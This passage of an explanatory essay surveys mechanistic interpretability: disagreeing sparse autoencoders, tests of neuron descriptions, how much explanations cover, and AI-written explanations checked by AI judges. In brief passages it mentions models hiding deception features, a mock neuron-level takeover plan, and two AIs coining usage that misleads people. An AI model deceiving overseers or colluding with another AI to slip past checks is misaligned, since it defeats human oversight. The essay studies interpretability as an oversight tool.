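They also showed this on language models with random parameters. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. The untrained models could not do it, yet with flexible maps, 100% of the swaps produced the predicted change.

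Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which add up fixed multiples of the numbers in an activation. But this restriction works only if the network stores its variables in a linear form. The magnetic robot stores the cosine and sine of its heading, and no linear map turns those two numbers into an angle in degrees. An engineer who looked only for a linear code of the angle would miss a heading the robot plainly uses. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for a better fit.

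A network could work mostly with linear features that people find very hard to interpret, so the discussion of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* treats linearity and interpretability as separate claims.

### Sparse autoencoders that disagree

Sparse autoencoders have a version of the same problem. Suppose a network stores a coloured shape by adding a direction for its colour, red or blue, to a direction for its shape, circle or square. One autoencoder might learn the features "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", and use two at a time. Another might learn "red circle", "red square", "blue circle" and "blue square", and use one at a time. Both rebuild every activation perfectly, but the second is sparser, so training would tend to favour it. If later layers process colour and shape separately, though, the first autoencoder's features describe the network's code better.

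Autoencoders can learn different features even when researchers build them in the same way. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random numbers used to start training. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of those features between runs. The problem appeared in three language models and with several autoencoder designs, though an older design was more stable than a newer, widely used one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

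Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, but that its features shouldn't be treated as a complete list of those the model uses. A feature that appears in one training run but not another may still be informative, much as two maps of a city can mark different landmarks. A researcher who searches one autoencoder for a feature related to deception and finds none could wrongly conclude that the model has none, when another run might still contain one.

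A feature can also match a concept well but have almost no causal effect. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), Abhinav Menon and colleagues trained small models on artificial languages whose grammars they knew. Some autoencoder features tracked grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, but changing those features barely affected what the model computed. The researchers suggested training autoencoders to favour features with causal effects, and tried this in preliminary experiments. Common overall scores do not reveal the problem, because autoencoders can score similarly on trained networks and on networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

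By 2025, many researchers had become less hopeful about the method. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that teams mapping the same model got different results. A feature that seemed to stand for God might also respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no evident connection to religion. In practical tasks such as lie detection, the features generally did no better than simpler methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on autoencoder features, and it gave autoencoders lower priority.

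### Narrowing the choice

Some rival explanations are better than others. An explanation that researchers built from one set of inputs should predict what happens on other inputs, preferably ones where its rivals predict something else. For example, the account of line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the "@@" illusion.

Interventions narrow the choice further if they set a state to a particular value. In the modular-addition network, for example, researchers replaced neurons' activity with values calculated from formulas. The best experiment on the four-neuron network would set each neuron separately and record the exact total, instead of deleting a pair and checking whether the network still answers correctly.

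Agreement between methods helps confirm a decoding when the methods would go wrong for different reasons, as when the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders agree on planned rhymes. Agreement between two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data would be weaker evidence, since both might merge colour and shape in the same unhelpful way. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a framework in which an explanation has to meet several complementary criteria.

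Researchers can also run the whole procedure on a network with random parameters. If the procedure finds the same algorithm there, its success on the trained network is little evidence that the trained network uses that algorithm. More than one explanation may pass these checks, but those that pass can still give the same answer for everything the researcher needs to predict.

### How much current explanations cover

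An explanation can be right and still cover very little of a model. Coverage percentages are hard to compare because they measure different things. Natural language autoencoders explain 60 to 80% of the variance in a model's activations, which is not the same as explaining that share of its knowledge or behaviour. Suppose an activation contains 100 numbers that vary independently and by equal amounts, and one of them determines whether the model refuses a request. A description that captured the other 99 would explain 99% of the variance but leave out whether the model refuses.

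A stricter measure is how often researchers can explain what a model did on a given prompt. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even when they succeeded, they found only a small part of the mechanism. Chris Olah, a founder of this line of research, has warned that much of what networks contain may be effectively unobservable "dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*).

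### Are single neurons legible after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, offered a much more hopeful view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers gave up on single neurons too early. They gave up because many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones.

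The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that it detects a pointed, V-like shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In his account, many other neurons that respond to odd mixtures began with one meaning and then added related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

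He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that help deep layers learn. He judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in the new network's last layer easy to interpret, whereas he had found almost no interpretable ones in the original's. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than to arbitrary mixtures.

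A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". It estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what is treated as a single thing.

In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The audit's figure is 90%, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two aren't directly comparable, because the models and standards differ. A new figure for GPT-2 XL itself is a closer comparison. Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in that model had one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample that size is about four percentage points, so the result depends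 far more on how "one main meaning" is defined than on chance.

A neuron's responses can have more in common than they appear to. In a case thezvi quotes, a neuron responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found that they contained words with "pr". But a determined person can find a theme in almost any list, so a theme should count only if it predicts new cases, as the V shape does. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

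### Testing the neuron descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, supplies some of the missing tests. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each time it processed text raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore seems to come from its strongest activity, which is also the easiest to describe. The weak activity may still matter, though, because an average error can hide serious damage to a rare skill.

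AI agents described each neuron they studied, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict the neurons' activity. The judge could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron's activity and substituted values that the judge had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that substitution could repair, at least where the neuron was highly active.

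The 95% figure may overstate how well the judge would do in practice. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to one passage in a thousand, and the judge classifies 95% of both kinds of passage correctly. Out of 100,000 passages, it would pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, along with 4,995 that don't, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be right. Random text is also easy to reject. The description "cooking" might do well against it but fail to explain why the neuron responds to baking and not to frying.

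A description of what activates a neuron can also miss what the neuron does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely both in answers about the author of the fourth Gospel and in answers about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention "John".

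When researchers looked at neurons' contributions this way, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. This supports Cammarata's view that much of the apparent disorder comes from how researchers describe neurons, although the evidence covers only one part of the model's computation.

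### From legible neurons to complex behaviour

Nanda's more serious objection concerns completeness. Hindustan Times illustrates it with a deliberately absurd example, in which a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The general problem is real. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and most behaviour depends on more than two neurons. Almost all of these combinations are probably unimportant, but a list of neuron meanings does not identify the ones that matter.

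Small gaps in understanding also add up. If researchers understand 90% of neurons, and a behaviour depends on ten neurons chosen independently, they understand all ten only 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. For twenty neurons the figure is 12%. This is only a rough guide, because real circuits are not random samples and a network can have backup routes. But it shows how researchers could understand most neurons and still not explain many complex behaviours.

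Cammarata expects the gaps to shrink faster than this suggests. He compares interpretation to a jigsaw puzzle, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing. He thinks understanding a whole network might therefore be easier than extracting only a vague concept such as deception. He also suggests that this approach might be most of what researchers need, but calls that claim highly speculative. So far, the published results are much stronger on individual neurons than on long chains of reasoning, where a test would have to predict how the neurons act together.

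### Do large networks have compact explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue on philosophical grounds that trained networks contain implicit explanations, which people can extract and understand. They reason that a network that performs well on new data must have found regularities in its training data, because memorised answers would not help it. If so, researchers can ask how well a proposed explanation fits what the network has found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that make this success possible, a view they call explanatory optimism.

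Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject this hope in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, complex systems whose behaviour comes from vast numbers of interacting parts. They argue that people should not expect to reduce such a system to a mechanism simple enough to understand, and that years of work on neural networks have given little reason to think otherwise. They recommend studying larger patterns in a model's activity before trying to explain its parts. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* reports that in October 2024 Yoshua Bengio also did not expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons. He hoped instead to build systems whose reasoning divides into interpretable parts.

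A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes. A description a thousand times shorter would still fill 64 megabytes, about as much text as a hundred long books. To fit into a long article, the description would have to be about 64 kilobytes, a million times shorter than the model. The model's ability to generalise is a reason to expect some compression, but not a reason to expect that a description a million times shorter would keep everything important.

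Meteorologists understand a good deal about the weather from summaries such as temperature and pressure, and they can look more closely at one storm when they need to. A similar summary of a large network might be accurate for some purposes and useless for others, so the comparison with weather does not settle how well humans can understand networks. The case for optimism is strongest for skills that follow a rule, such as modular addition, and weakest for behaviour that depends on thousands of loosely related facts.

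### Explanations that machines write and check

A complete explanation of a large model would take people too long to produce by hand. In a post quoted in Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215*, Cammarata expects automated scientists to solve interpretability by the time people need it most. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes one way to divide the work. AI agents break a neuron's responses into simple conditions that tests could disprove, then group them into separate meanings. For example, one neuron might respond both to talk of causes and to certain uses of prepositions.

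Such an explanation gives people understanding only if they can use it on new cases. A student can understand an engine from a textbook without having discovered anything in it, and in principle it makes no difference if an AI wrote the book. The judge in the Goodfire study was a model. Its success shows that the descriptions contain useful information, but people might do better or worse with them. Researchers could find out by giving people the same descriptions and prediction task.

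People may know that the explanations are reliable even if nobody reads them. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer that four colours are enough for any flat map. Mathematicians understood why checking a finite list of cases would prove the theorem, but the computer checked more than a thousand of those cases. Similarly, at 20 words per neuron, a file describing every neuron in GPT-2 XL would contain about six million words. Researchers could understand how the file was made and look up any entry without understanding the network as a whole.

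Comparing AI judges to computers that check proofs makes the judges seem more reliable than they are, because a proof checker follows exact rules and a language model does not. An AI that writes explanations and another that checks them may also miss the same errors. If each misses 10% of errors independently, only 1% get past both, but if both miss the same ones, the second check adds nothing. The two might even come to use words in ways that work between them but mislead people, as happened with some small natural language autoencoders.

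People can guard against this by testing a random sample themselves. If they check 300 descriptions and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the descriptions are wrong, because a 1% error rate would produce a sample with no errors only about 5% of the time. Even then, about 3,000 of the descriptions for GPT-2 XL could be wrong, and a random sample would probably miss a rare error that mattered.
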